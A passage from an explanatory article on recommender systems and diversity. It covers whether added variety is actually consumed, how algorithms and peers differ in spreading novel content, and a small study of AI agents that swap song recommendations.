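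Finally, people may skip what a platform adds for variety. In Li and colleagues' test, correcting for category averages raised the number of categories shown by 3.4%, but the number that people properly watched or reacted to rose by only 0.4%. The second count used broader categories, so the real gap may be smaller. Counting only what appears on screen can therefore overstate the gain in variety.

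How an unfamiliar item reaches people also affects whether they try it. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (Huang, Ji and Lin, 2025), an experiment with over 2.1 million WeChat users, found that friends exposed people to more novel content, but people engaged more with the novel content that algorithms chose. On Deezer, giving the Daily Mix playlists descriptive titles raised the share of users who played one by 24.9%, though the recommendations hadn't changed.

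Conversation might help too. In *Beyond Serendipity*, Moribe and Ushiama (2026) had 14 people swap song recommendations with AI agents. Participants rated an agent with tastes close to their own, but not identical, higher for expanding their interests than an agent without tastes (5.21 compared with 4.43). An agent with distant tastes had no clear effect on average, but some participants liked it best. The study is tiny, but it suggests that the right amount of unfamiliarity differs from person to person, so a single λ can't suit all users.
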